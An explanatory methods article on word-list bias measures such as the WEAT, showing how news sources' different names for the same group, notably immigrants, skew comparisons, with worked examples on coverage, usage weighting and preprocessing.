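# Word-list measures of social bias when sources name the same group differently

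## How a word list becomes a bias score

Researchers use word-list measures of social bias to estimate how a body of text portrays a social group. They choose words that stand for the group, such as first names common among its members, and words that stand for a quality and its opposite, such as *love* for pleasantness and *hatred* for unpleasantness. A program then calculates how similarly the two kinds of word are used in the text. The best-known such measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

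Researchers have since applied the WEAT and related measures to newspapers, tweets and a century of books, often to compare one source with another. A source can be a news outlet, a political party or an online community, as long as the study measures its texts together. The corpus is the full collection of texts from all the sources. Comparisons can go wrong when two sources use different names for the same people and the word list includes only the name that one of them prefers. How much harm this does depends on how the score is calculated.

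### Words as lists of numbers

Every measure of this family relies on an old idea in linguistics, that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who reads about ongchoi sautéed with garlic or served over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in the same company, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

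A computer can make the same guess by counting. It takes every occurrence of a word in the corpus, looks a few words to either side, and tallies what it finds there. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| Word | near *pie* | near *data* | near *computer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cherry* | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| *digital* | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| *information* | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a direction in space. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Dividing by length keeps frequent words, which have long vectors, from looking similar to nearly everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. *Digital* and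 *information* have a cosine of .996, while *cherry* and *information* have a cosine of .018.

A word embedding is a more compact vector, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers, that a program learns from the corpus instead of counting directly. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) described the training method behind word2vec, one of the two embedding programs that matter most here. The program gives every word a random vector, then reads through the text. Where it finds *apricot* next to *jam*, it moves their vectors a little closer together. It also draws a few words at random, perhaps *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, and moves the vector for *apricot* a little away from theirs. By the end, words that appear near similar words have similar vectors. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced the other program,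 which works from co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus and produces vectors of the same general kind.

Both programs give each spelling one vector. *Alien* meaning a foreigner and *alien* meaning an extraterrestrial therefore share a vector, which blends the contexts of both. A phrase such as *illegal alien* gets no vector unless someone joins its words into a single unit before training.

### One embedding for each source

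Engineers who build language software usually want an embedding trained on as much text as possible and care little where the text came from. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) call this the downstream-centered view and contrast it with a corpus-centered view, in which researchers study the source itself. These researchers treat an embedding's bias, which an engineer would see as a defect, as a measurement of the source.

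Their example is the word *marijuana*. They trained one embedding on the sports pages of the New York Times, another on the Reddit forum AskScience and a third on the opinions of a US federal appeals court, then looked up the words nearest to *marijuana* in each. The sports pages yielded *testing*, *steroid* and *suspensions*, AskScience yielded *tobacco* and *caffeine*, and the court opinions yielded words including *heroin*, *kilograms* and *distribute*. If they had pooled the three corpora, *marijuana* would have had one blended vector, and the differences between the sources would not have been visible.

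A study that compares newspapers trains a separate embedding on each newspaper or political camp and computes the same score in each. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, describe such embeddings as a proxy from which they derive the bias in the original corpus. A researcher cannot directly compare vectors from different embeddings, because each training run starts from random values and settles on its own orientation. The WEAT avoids this problem because it uses only cosines between words in the same embedding, which do not depend on the orientation.

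There is decent evidence that the proxy carries real information. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) measured how close the names of occupations lay to words for women relative to words for men, using a distance measure related to the WEAT. In an embedding of Google News, the result tracked the share of women in each occupation, accounting for 46% of the variance. The relationship also held in a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990. Crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each job was predicted the embedding scores better than the employment figures did, and the employment figures were no longer significant once the regression included the ratings. So the embedding seems to reflect what people associate with a job more than who holds it. Gender is a favourable case, though, because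 almost any English text uses *she* and *woman*, whatever its politics.

The proxy is also noisier than it looks. Antoniak and Mimno stress that an embedding measures a curated corpus, in which some documents are missing and others over-represented, and measures the people who wrote the texts only indirectly. They retrained embeddings on random resamples of the same documents and found that the results could change completely. When they used one federal appeals court's opinions, the words nearest to *abortion* concerned viability and surgery in one run, jails and visits in another, and family members in a third. They advise averaging over many resamples, particularly for small corpora. About twenty were enough in their experiments.

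### The Word Embedding Association Test

The WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment that Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998. Participants sort words by pressing one of two buttons. Most people are faster when flowers share a button with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped, and the difference in speed is the measure of association. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and kept the psychologists' word lists.

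The test needs four lists. Two of them hold target words, which stand for the social groups, and two hold attribute words, which stand for the quality in question. Caliskan and colleagues used these for their test of gender and careers:

- Target words, male names (*X*): John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill
- Target words, female names (*Y*): Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna
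- Attribute words, career (*A*): executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career
- Attribute words, family (*B*): home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives

The calculation starts with one target word *w* at a time. Take its average cosine with the career words and subtract its average cosine with the family words:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

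A positive value means that the name lies closer to the career words. The next step averages these values over the male names, does the same for the female names, and takes the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation of s over all the names, male and female together, gives the effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

As an invented example, suppose s is 0.10 for John, 0.06 for Paul, 0.02 for Lisa and −0.02 for Amy. The male average is 0.08, the female average is 0, and the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.045. The effect size is 0.08 / 0.045, or about 1.8.

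With target sets of equal size, d runs from −2 to 2, and 0 means no difference between the groups. It can't go beyond these limits because the standard deviation is taken over all the names together, so it includes the gap between the two sets and is always at least half that gap. It equals half the gap only when all male names share one value of s and all female names share another. An effect size near 2 therefore means that the lists separate cleanly, which can happen even when the underlying cosines differ very little.

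On the real lists, Caliskan and colleagues obtained an effect size of 1.81, compared with 0.72 in the online IAT, which had about 39,000 participants. For European-American against African-American names, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, they obtained 1.41, compared with the IAT's 1.17. They warn against treating the two tests' effect sizes as if they were on the same scale, because the IAT's subjects are people and the WEAT's "subjects" are words.

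Because d is a difference between two groups, it cannot show how a source treats one group on its own. If the score for immigrants against citizens rises, the change may come from either list. For this reason, Papakyriakopoulos and Zuckerman, in *The Media During the Rise of Trump* (2021), scored each group separately against long lists of positive and negative words and subtracted the average score of randomly chosen words as a baseline.

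Studies also differ in which lists they call targets. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses words for home, work and politics as targets and gender words as attributes. Spliethöver and colleagues likewise compute s for each attribute word against the two group lists. The numerator is the same as when s is computed for each group word, because both versions add and subtract the same four average cosines. The denominator differs because it is the spread of s across whichever words are scored. The two versions can therefore give different scores for the same lists in the same embedding, so comparing published figures requires checking which version each study used.

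### What the permutation test covers

Studies report a p-value from a permutation test alongside the effect size. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of target words do not differ in their relative similarity to the two sets of attribute words. The program pools the target words, divides them again into two sets of the original size in every possible way, and recomputes the difference each time. The p-value is the share of these divisions that produce a larger difference than the original division. (Caliskan and colleagues write that the attribute words are permuted, but their formula re-divides the target words.) Two lists of eight names allow 12,870 divisions, but two lists of 25 allow more than a hundred trillion, so in practice a program would draw a random sample of them.

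A large effect size does not guarantee a small p-value, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes. In the invented example, four names can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so even though the real split gives the largest difference, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in six.

The permutation test only regroups words that are already on the lists, so it can't account for terms the researchers left out. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) overstates what the test does by describing it as a check on whether a score is significant given that the researchers could have selected other terms. If a newspaper nearly always writes *alien* and the list contains only *immigrant*, no permutation will include *alien*, but the p-value can still be tiny.

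*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes studies of this type for usually working with small word lists, many of which include no neutral words for comparison. To address sensitivity to list composition, the Japanese study adds a bootstrap, which recomputes a score on many random resamples. Resampling a list can show how much the score depends on a few of its entries, but it cannot add words that the list is missing.

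### From auditing software to comparing newspapers

Caliskan and colleagues were thinking mainly about software. They chose a ready-made GloVe embedding, trained on 840 billion words of web text, because products might well use the same one. They worried, for example, that a program for rating the sentiment of film reviews could score a sentence lower merely because it contained an African-American name. But they also suggested that the WEAT could reveal differences between demographic groups, given large corpora written by members of each group, and perhaps even the associations of people who died long ago.

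Papakyriakopoulos and Zuckerman trained 360 embeddings, one for each month and political leaning, on US online news from 2013 to 2019, drawn from a collection of over 54 million articles. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026) compared gender bias in 2018 tweets from 51 US regions and 99 countries with statistics on education, politics, economics and health. Researchers still use the method for software too, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists versions for whole sentences and for newer language models, which give a word a different vector in each context.

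Word lists had to meet a new requirement when researchers moved from auditing one large embedding to comparing many small ones. A poor list already gave a poor answer about a single embedding. In a comparison, researchers normally choose one list in advance, apply it to every source, and interpret any difference in score as a difference in how the sources portray the group. This assumes that the listed words represent the group equally well in every source.

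There were early signs that this could fail. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African-American names from the psychologists' list because they were too rare in the web text, and then dropped as many European-American names at random to keep the sets equal. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) applies the WEAT to historical Caribbean newspapers, which were less likely to mention non-white people by name. To compare white and non-white people, it therefore uses the names of African, Caribbean and European countries instead of personal names. This avoids one problem but creates another, since a country is not the same as the people who come from it.

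In political news, the name for a group may itself be disputed. Spliethöver and colleagues measured bias towards women, African Americans and Muslims in about 520,000 articles from 47 US outlets, using the same word lists for liberal, neutral and conservative outlets. Some scores went against what they had expected from psychology research, and they suggested the word lists as one possible reason. They illustrated this with a group they had not tested. Liberal media, they wrote, may call people who come to the US from another country "immigrants", while conservative media may prefer "alien". A list with only one of these terms cannot properly capture what a source associates with the group, so it cannot properly capture the social bias in the source's texts either.

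## Checking whether sources name the group differently

A researcher can check what each source calls a group before computing any score. For immigration in the US press, the evidence is less clear-cut than the example Spliethöver and colleagues gave, in which liberal outlets write "immigrant" and conservative outlets write "alien".

### What US news outlets write

AllSides, a company that rates news outlets by political leaning, analyzed 100 articles from 2023 about immigration across the southern US border, five from each of ten outlets on the left and ten on the right. All ten outlets on the right used "illegal" to describe people. "Alien" appeared mostly on the right, while "undocumented", "migrant" and "refugee" were more common on the left.

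Several outlets mixed their terms. Slate, on the left, used both "illegal" and "undocumented". The Daily Beast used "illegal crossers", and the Washington Post occasionally used "illegal immigrants". On the right, the Washington Examiner and the Post Millennial both used "undocumented", though far less often than "illegal". Right-leaning outlets also used plain "migrants" and "immigrants" in some of the headlines AllSides collected.

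AllSides counted an outlet as using a word if the word appeared at least once, so an outlet that wrote "illegal immigrant" once counts the same as one that wrote it in every paragraph. A bias measure depends on the usage share, which is the share of a source's references to the group that use one particular name. The AllSides comparison doesn't give this share.

The headlines also suggest that conservative sources typically use the phrase "illegal immigrant", which contains the word "immigrant". A fixed list containing only "immigrant" would therefore still pick up most of these references, unless the researcher had joined the phrase into a single unit before training. Either way, it would miss "aliens" and "illegals", so how badly it fails on conservative news also depends on how common those words are.

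### Partisan phrases in Congress

Better counts exist for politicians. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) ranked every two- and three-word phrase in the 2005 Congressional Record by how unevenly the two parties used it. Their statistic, Pearson's chi-squared, compares each party's count for a phrase with that party's count for all other phrases. It gives little weight to rare phrases, so a phrase that one Republican used once does not rank at the top. "Illegal aliens" ranked fourth among two-word Republican phrases and "illegal immigration" ninth.

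Their published list of top Democratic phrases has no name for immigrants at all. Democrats may have used other names, or they may have talked about immigrants less. A lopsided count for one phrase cannot separate these explanations. It helps to have both names for the same thing, as Gentzkow and Shapiro do for the federal tax on inheritances:

| Speakers | "death tax" | "estate tax" | Usage share of "death tax" |
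|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in Congress | 365 | 46 | 89% |
| Democrats in Congress | 35 | 195 | 15% |

Newspapers differed in the same direction as the parties, but less. The Washington Post used the Democrats' term, "estate tax", 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often. The usage share of "death tax" was therefore about 7% in the Post and 43% in the Times, a gap half as wide as the one between the parties. Estimates of naming differences in the press will probably be too large if they are based on party vocabulary.

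Party vocabulary can also mislead when a source uses it for reasons unrelated to party. Gentzkow and Shapiro scored newspapers by how closely their phrases resembled each party's, and had to exclude the Chicago Defender because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that score came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts a liberal speaker in Congress. The Defender is a Black newspaper, so it had plenty of nonpartisan reasons to use the phrase.

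*Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) extended the analysis to speeches from 1873 to 2016. It estimated how confidently a listener could guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech. This rose from 57% in 1989–90 to 73% by 2007–09, where 50% is chance. Most of the rise came from the parties using different phrases for the same topic, and immigration was among the topics with the largest rise. The model estimated that in 2007–08 Republicans used "illeg immigr" 34 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats used it 7 times. The phrase is shortened because software cut words to their stems. This merges "illegal immigrant", a name for a person, with "illegal immigration", a name for an act, so the count is only a rough guide to what either party calls people.

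Gentzkow and colleagues also showed how easily such comparisons produce false differences. With about half a million distinct phrases, many occur only a handful of times, and some of those will come mostly from one party by chance. When the team assigned speakers to parties at random, the standard estimate still showed substantial partisanship. A researcher scanning two newspapers for distinctive names can run the same check by shuffling the articles between them, repeating the scan, and counting how many names appear distinctive by chance.

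### Names that change by decision

A word list that suits a source in one year may not suit it a few years later, because editors and officials sometimes change a name abruptly. The Associated Press (AP) supplies stories to newspapers across the country, and many newsrooms follow its stylebook. According to Colorlines, a news site that campaigned against the phrase, AP adopted "illegal immigrant" as its neutral term in 2003. Columbia Journalism Review's *No more ‘illegal immigrants’ in AP stories* (2013) reported that AP dropped the phrase on April 2, 2013. In the new entry, which Poynter reprinted, AP told writers to "use illegal only to refer to an action, not a person", though they could write that someone was living in a country illegally.

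The Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and USA Today followed within weeks, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The New York Times kept its own rules, which as of 2020 avoided "alien" but still allowed "illegal" for immigrants without legal status, alongside "undocumented" and "unauthorized", as Zaveri (2020) reported in *This Lawmaker Wants to Remove the Words ‘Illegal Alien’ From the Law*.

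Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used AP's ban to study the effect of changing a group's name. Outlets differ in how much AP copy they print, so the ban should have changed language most at the outlets that print the most. Bylines miss much of this copy. Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023) shows that even among articles whose opening paragraph was almost identical to an AP dispatch, no more than 60% credited AP. Djourelova therefore also used a plagiarism detector, which flagged an article if over half its text matched a dispatch from the previous day.

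After AP banned "illegal immigrant", the phrase almost vanished from its own feed. In daily print newspapers, its use relative to "immigrant" fell from an average of 30% before the ban to 16% after it. That drop includes papers that printed no AP copy, and it also reflects any other changes in those years. Djourelova's *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2020), an earlier version of the published study, isolates the effect of the ban by comparing outlets that relied on AP with those that didn't. Articles mentioning the phrase fell by 28% in the AP-reliant outlets relative to the others. The American Economic Association's summary of the published study, *The power of word choice* (2023), adds that the decline was sharper in left-leaning outlets, so one supplier's decision changed how much left- and right-leaning outlets differed in naming the group.

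After AP banned the phrase "illegal immigrant" in April 2013, its writers mostly left out the direct reference to legal status instead of using another label. The amount of immigration coverage, its political slant and its sentiment did not change with the ban. AP is therefore an unusually clean case of a source that changed a group's name while treating the group much as before. A WEAT score for "immigrant" could still have changed just because the word no longer appeared next to "illegal".

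Readers' views seem to have shifted slightly in response. Djourelova compared answers to a large election survey across counties whose newspapers relied on AP to different degrees. After the ban, support for more border security was 0.8 percentage points lower in a county one standard deviation higher in AP reliance, about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Reliance on Reuters, which made no such change until 2014, had no similar effect, and views on health care and gay marriage did not change. The effect was concentrated among self-described moderates with less exposure to immigrants.

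In older sources, the choice of name does not follow political side as consistently. Colorlines counted articles in the New York Times from 2006 and 2007 and found 1,483 that labeled people "illegal" or "alien", against 171 that used "undocumented" or "unauthorized". The Los Angeles Times had 1,411 against 218 in 1994. An article that used both kinds of label could appear in both totals, but that would not explain such a large imbalance. Politicians also switched terms. Senator Charles Schumer, a Democrat, spoke repeatedly of "undocumented" immigrants in 2006, but in a 2009 speech he said "illegal" 30 times and "alien" 9 times, and argued that "undocumented workers" made the government sound unserious about illegal immigration.

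Government agencies have also reversed themselves. In the 1970s, the Carter administration's immigration service forbade its staff to use "illegal alien" and substituted "undocumented workers" or "undocumented alien", according to Colorlines. In 2018, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to write "illegal aliens" in news releases and to avoid "undocumented", according to Zaveri. The Library of Congress announced in 2016 that it would remove "illegal alien" from its subject headings, then backed down under pressure from House Republicans. Newspapers quote and paraphrase officials, so a change of administration can alter a newspaper's vocabulary even if its own style rules stay the same.

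### "Gay" and "homosexual" in the New York Times

The New York Times is an example outside immigration where the effect on an embedding is visible. The newspaper began using "gay" in its own text in 1987. Since 2013 it has used "homosexual" only when referring to sexual activity or clinical orientation, or in quotations and paraphrases. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) studied the newspaper's articles from 1986 to 2015. By 2014, 3,669 paragraphs contained "gay" and 208 contained "homosexual".

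They trained an embedding for each year, found the 500 words nearest to each name, and averaged those words' scores in a dictionary that rates words from unpleasant to pleasant. Over the thirty years, the average rose for "gay" and fell slightly for "homosexual". In 2015 the words closest to "gay" included *couples*, *marriage* and *equality*, while those closest to "homosexual" included *bestiality*, *pedophilia* and *adultery*.

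A researcher who put only "homosexual" on a fixed list would conclude that the newspaper had become slightly more hostile. But Mendelsohn and colleagues' combined vector for all the LGBTQ terms they tracked moved towards more pleasant words. This is probably partly because the newspaper restricted its use of "homosexual". When editors keep a name mainly for clinical contexts and other people's statements, it is no longer a representative sample of how they write about the group.

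Their combined list also leaves out "queer" and "trans", because in the earlier years those words more often had other meanings.

### Measuring coverage by hand

These comparisons mostly count names that the researcher already had in mind. They can show that a source prefers one known name to another, but they cannot show how many references use a name nobody thought of. The figure that answers this is coverage, the share of a source's references to a group that the word list catches:

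coverage = references that use a listed name / all references to the group

Studies commonly check a query by judging the relevance of a sample of the articles it returned. Chen, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2023), in *Partisan US News Media Representations of Syrian Refugees*, collected articles from 228 US outlets with one fixed query, which required "Syria" or "Syrian" together with "refugee", "asylum-seeker", "migrant", "immigrant" or "displaced". Two reviewers read 100 of the resulting articles and judged 95% relevant. This is good evidence that the query returned few irrelevant articles, but the check could not detect relevant articles that the query missed, because every article the reviewers read had already matched it.

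To measure coverage, the sample has to come from articles selected without using the group's names. Random selection is safest, but if only one article in fifty mentions immigrants, finding 100 that do means reading about 5,000. A faster method is to draw at random from articles that contain any of a broad set of topic words, such as *border*, *visa*, *deport* or *citizenship*. This can miss articles that mention immigrants in passing, so it helps to read a small, fully random sample too.

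Before anyone reads the articles, the researcher writes down who belongs to the group. "People who moved to the US from another country" and "people living in the US without authorization" are different groups, and the same list can have high coverage of one and low coverage of the other. A reader then marks every noun or phrase that refers to the group, including descriptions such as "people who crossed the border illegally". The reader can skip pronouns, since no name list would contain them. A second reader should mark some of the same articles independently, because people disagree about vague references.

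It also helps to record where each name came from. Mendelsohn and colleagues kept quotations because journalists choose whom to quote. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded AP stories because one of their databases lacked the wire stories that some newspapers reprinted, so they measured what each newspaper wrote itself. Either choice can be right, but the hand-read sample has to follow the same rule as the corpus that trains the embedding. If the corpus spans a known change, such as AP's in 2013, the years before and after need separate samples.

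Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher reads 100 articles from each of two newspapers and finds 400 references to immigrants in each:

| Name used | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| "immigrant" without "illegal" | 200 | 80 |
| "illegal immigrant" | 8 | 112 |
| "migrant" | 120 | 72 |
| "alien" or "illegal alien" | 0 | 64 |
| anything else | 72 | 72 |

The fixed list contains only "immigrant" and its plural. If the embedding program treats every word separately, the list also matches "illegal immigrant", and coverage is 208/400, or 52%, in newspaper A and 192/400, or 48%, in newspaper B. If the researcher joined "illegal immigrant" into a single unit, the list doesn't match it, and coverage is 50% in A but only 20% in B. The newspapers and the list are the same in both calculations, so the change in coverage comes only from how the text was prepared.

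These percentages come from a sample, so they need an interval. The usual approximate 95% interval for a share *p* based on *n* independent references is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

References are rarely independent, though. A journalist who writes "migrant" in the first paragraph will probably write it again in the fifth. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of references per article and ρ measures how consistently an article uses one name, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Here *m* is 4, so if ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 2.5 and 400 references carry as much information as 160 independent ones. A researcher can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole articles many times and measuring how much coverage varies.

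With 160 instead of 400 and the phrase joined, coverage is 50% ± 8 points in A and 20% ± 6 points in B. The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which gives 30 ± 10 points. With the words kept separate, the gap is 4 ± 11 points, so it could be zero or as large as 15.

The formula doesn't work for names that never appear. Newspaper A's count for "alien" is 0, so the formula would give an interval of zero width. A simple substitute is to use 3/n as the upper limit. Here that is 3/160, so "alien" probably accounts for less than 2% of A's references.

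On the same assumptions, a sample of five articles from an outlet, the number AllSides used, would leave a margin of about 35 points around a share of 50%. A reader could notice that the outlet uses a word, but couldn't say how often. Measuring the gap between two newspapers to within 5 points would require reading about 480 articles from each.

### How large a gap should stop the comparison

No coverage threshold is standard, because the error depends both on how many references the list misses and on how differently the source writes around the missed names. If newspaper B used "alien" in the same kinds of sentence as "immigrant", missing it would have little effect on the results. But if "alien" appears mainly in stories about crime, missing 16% of the references could hide much of the hostility that the study set out to measure.

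A researcher can still set a rule before computing any scores. Ten percentage points is a reasonable starting margin, though it is a judgment and has not been tested. If the whole interval for the gap lies beyond 10 points in either direction, the researcher should change the list before continuing the comparison. If the whole interval lies within 10 points either way, coverage is similar enough to continue. Otherwise, the researcher should read a larger sample. In the example, the joined version fails because its interval is 20 to 40 points. The version with separate words has an interval of −7 to 15 points, so it needs a larger sample.

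Even when two sources have similar coverage, low coverage in either is a reason to check which names the list leaves out. If two newspapers each have 30% coverage, the list could be missing entirely different names in each.

The usage shares matter even when coverage is high. With the words kept separate, the list covers about half the references in both newspapers. But "illegal" comes directly before 58% of the listed references in newspaper B and 4% of those in newspaper A. This alone would make the newspapers' vectors for "immigrant" differ.

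## What a missing name does to the score

The error in a score depends on coverage and on how a source writes the text around the missed names. It also depends on how the measure combines the names on the list. The following example shows this with two sources, two names and invented numbers.

### Two sources and two names

Source L and source R refer to immigrants equally often and use only the names "immigrant" and "alien". L uses "immigrant" in 90% of its references and "alien" in 10%, while R uses them in 30% and 70%. For each name, s is its average cosine similarity with pleasant words minus its average with unpleasant words. In both sources, s is +0.02 for "immigrant" and −0.10 for "alien", so the sources differ only in how often they use each name.

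If the list contains only "immigrant", both sources score +0.02. The list covers 90% of the references in L and 30% in R, but the scores don't reflect this difference.

Adding "alien" to the list still leaves no gap between the two sources' scores, even though coverage is then 100% in both. The WEAT takes an unweighted average over the words on a list, so each of the two names counts for half, however often a source uses it. Both sources therefore score (0.02 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.04.

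To recover the difference, the researcher has to weight each name by its usage share:

- L: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = +0.008
- R: 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × (−0.10) = −0.064

The average score for references to immigrants is therefore 0.072 lower in R than in L. This difference comes entirely from naming rather than treatment, so whether to call it a bias is a separate decision.

Suppose R uses "immigrant" only in favourable contexts, such as stories about people who founded companies or joined the army, and "alien" elsewhere. Then s for "immigrant" in R rises to +0.06, and everything else stays the same.

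| Case | How the score is built | L | R | R minus L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same s in both sources | "immigrant" only | +0.020 | +0.020 | 0 |
| | both names, equal weights | −0.040 | −0.040 | 0 |
| | both names, usage weights | +0.008 | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| R keeps "immigrant" for favourable contexts | "immigrant" only | +0.020 | +0.060 | +0.040 |
| | both names, equal weights | −0.040 | −0.020 | +0.020 |
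| | both names, usage weights | +0.008 | −0.052 | −0.060 |

In the second case, the one-word list ranks R as the friendlier source. Adding "alien" with equal weight halves R's apparent lead but still wrongly ranks R above L. R ranks below L only when the words are weighted by usage.

The error from a missing name follows a simple rule. If the researcher weights the listed names by usage, then

error = share of references missed × (average s of the listed references − average s of the missed references)

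For R in the second case, the one-word list misses 70% of references, and these score 0.16 lower than the rest, so the error is 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.112. For L, the error is 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012. The measured gap between the sources is therefore off by 0.112 − 0.012 = 0.100. If two sources have equal errors, the gap between them can be accurate even when coverage is low.

A score of zero deserves particular suspicion. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the WEAT can confirm that an embedding contains a stereotype but cannot prove that one is absent. This limit applies even to a good list, and when a list covers some sources' names for a group better than others', a zero may just mean that the sources treat the listed name alike.

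### Averaging scores or merging names

A researcher can replace every reference to the group, whether "immigrant" or "alien", with one artificial word and retrain the embedding instead of averaging scores. Training then produces a single vector from all the references, so frequent names count for more. The result is similar but not identical to that of usage weighting.

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) studies words with several meanings, such as *tie*, which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Using a simplified model of how people produce text, it proves that the vector for *tie* is approximately the average of the vectors its meanings would have had separately, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. If two names are merged into one word, that word's vector should likewise be approximately the average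 of the vectors the names would have had separately, weighted by how often each name occurs.

Their experiment tested almost exactly this. They picked random pairs of words from Wikipedia, replaced both words in each pair with an invented word, retrained the embedding, and compared the learned vector with the predicted one, the weighted average. With GloVe and 1,000 pairs, the average cosine between the two vectors was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, it fell to 0.77. A bias study would merge only a handful of names, so 0.91 is the relevant figure. That is still an angle of about 24 degrees, which could matter when the scores differ by only a few hundredths.

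Even if the theorem held exactly, the two methods would disagree slightly, because cosine divides by the length of the vector. The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves, so dividing by its length moves the score further from zero. Suppose the vectors for "immigrant" and "alien" have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. In the first case, merging them would give R a score of about −0.072 instead of −0.064, while L's score would barely change.

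Weighted scores take little compute and show whether omitting a name raises or lowers the result. If a study will publish the score, it is safer to retrain with the names merged and check whether the two methods agree.

### Names that disappear during processing

A name can be on the list and still have no effect on the score, because embedding programs discard words that occur too rarely. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, set the minimum at 100 occurrences. At that setting, the program would discard "alien" from L if L contained fewer than 1,000 references to immigrants. Spliethöver and colleagues note that the researcher then has to ignore the listed word, which makes embeddings harder to compare.

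With the two-word list, dropping "alien" from L would leave L at +0.02 and R at −0.04. This gap of 0.06 is close to the usage-weighted gap of 0.072 only because "alien" falls below the cutoff in L. If L used "alien" a few more times and the word passed the cutoff, L's score would fall to −0.04 and the gap would disappear.

Using only words that every embedding contains, as Valentini and colleagues did in their experiments on Wikipedia, keeps the lists equal. But this is a bad idea for comparing newspapers, because it deletes the names that one newspaper avoids. It is better to report which listed words each source's embedding contained and how often each word occurred.

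A word just above the minimum has a vector, but it isn't very reliable because the word appears in few contexts in the training text. Spliethöver and colleagues warn that bias measures implicitly assume that all words have vectors of similar quality. Equal weighting increases the effect of an unreliable vector on the score. If noise shifts s for "alien" in L by 0.05, the equally weighted score moves by 0.025 and the usage-weighted score by 0.005.

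Even a common name can be left out of the score if it has more than one word, because a phrase such as "illegal alien" has no vector of its own unless its words are joined into a single token. Removing punctuation, as Mendelsohn and colleagues did, turns "asylum-seeker" into either two words or one unfamiliar word. Averaging the vectors for "illegal" and "alien" is a poor substitute, because most uses of "illegal" may have nothing to do with people.

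Joining phrases before training solves this only if the joined phrase also goes on the list. Newspaper B in the coverage example used "immigrant" alone 80 times and "illegal immigrant" 112 times. Suppose s is +0.02 for the plain name and −0.08 for the phrase. If the words are kept separate, the vector for "immigrant" blends both uses, and its score is about −0.04. If the researcher joins the phrase but leaves it off the list, the score rises to +0.02, and the newspaper appears friendlier because of a preprocessing step.

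### The spread of the scores and the comparison group

The example so far has used s, but published studies usually report the effect size d, which is the difference between the groups divided by a standard deviation. Adding a hostile name increases both, so d can shrink even as measured hostility grows.

Suppose the comparison group has "citizen" at +0.05 and "citizens" at +0.07, and the immigrant list has "immigrant" at +0.01 and "immigrants" at +0.03. The difference between the group averages is −0.04, the standard deviation is 0.022, and d is about −1.8. The researcher then merges "immigrant" and "immigrants" into one entry at +0.02 and adds "alien" at −0.10. The difference grows to −0.10, but the standard deviation triples to 0.066, so d is about −1.5. Someone who saw only the effect sizes would conclude that there was less bias with the broader list.

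Another problem is that d is always 2 or −2 when each target list contains one word, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so dividing their difference by it gives 2 or −2. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" on the attributes "womanly" and "manly", the underlying difference was 0.001 and the effect size was 2.0. A study that compared only "immigrant" with "citizen" would get one of these two values from any newspaper. Reporting the undivided difference next to d avoids both problems.

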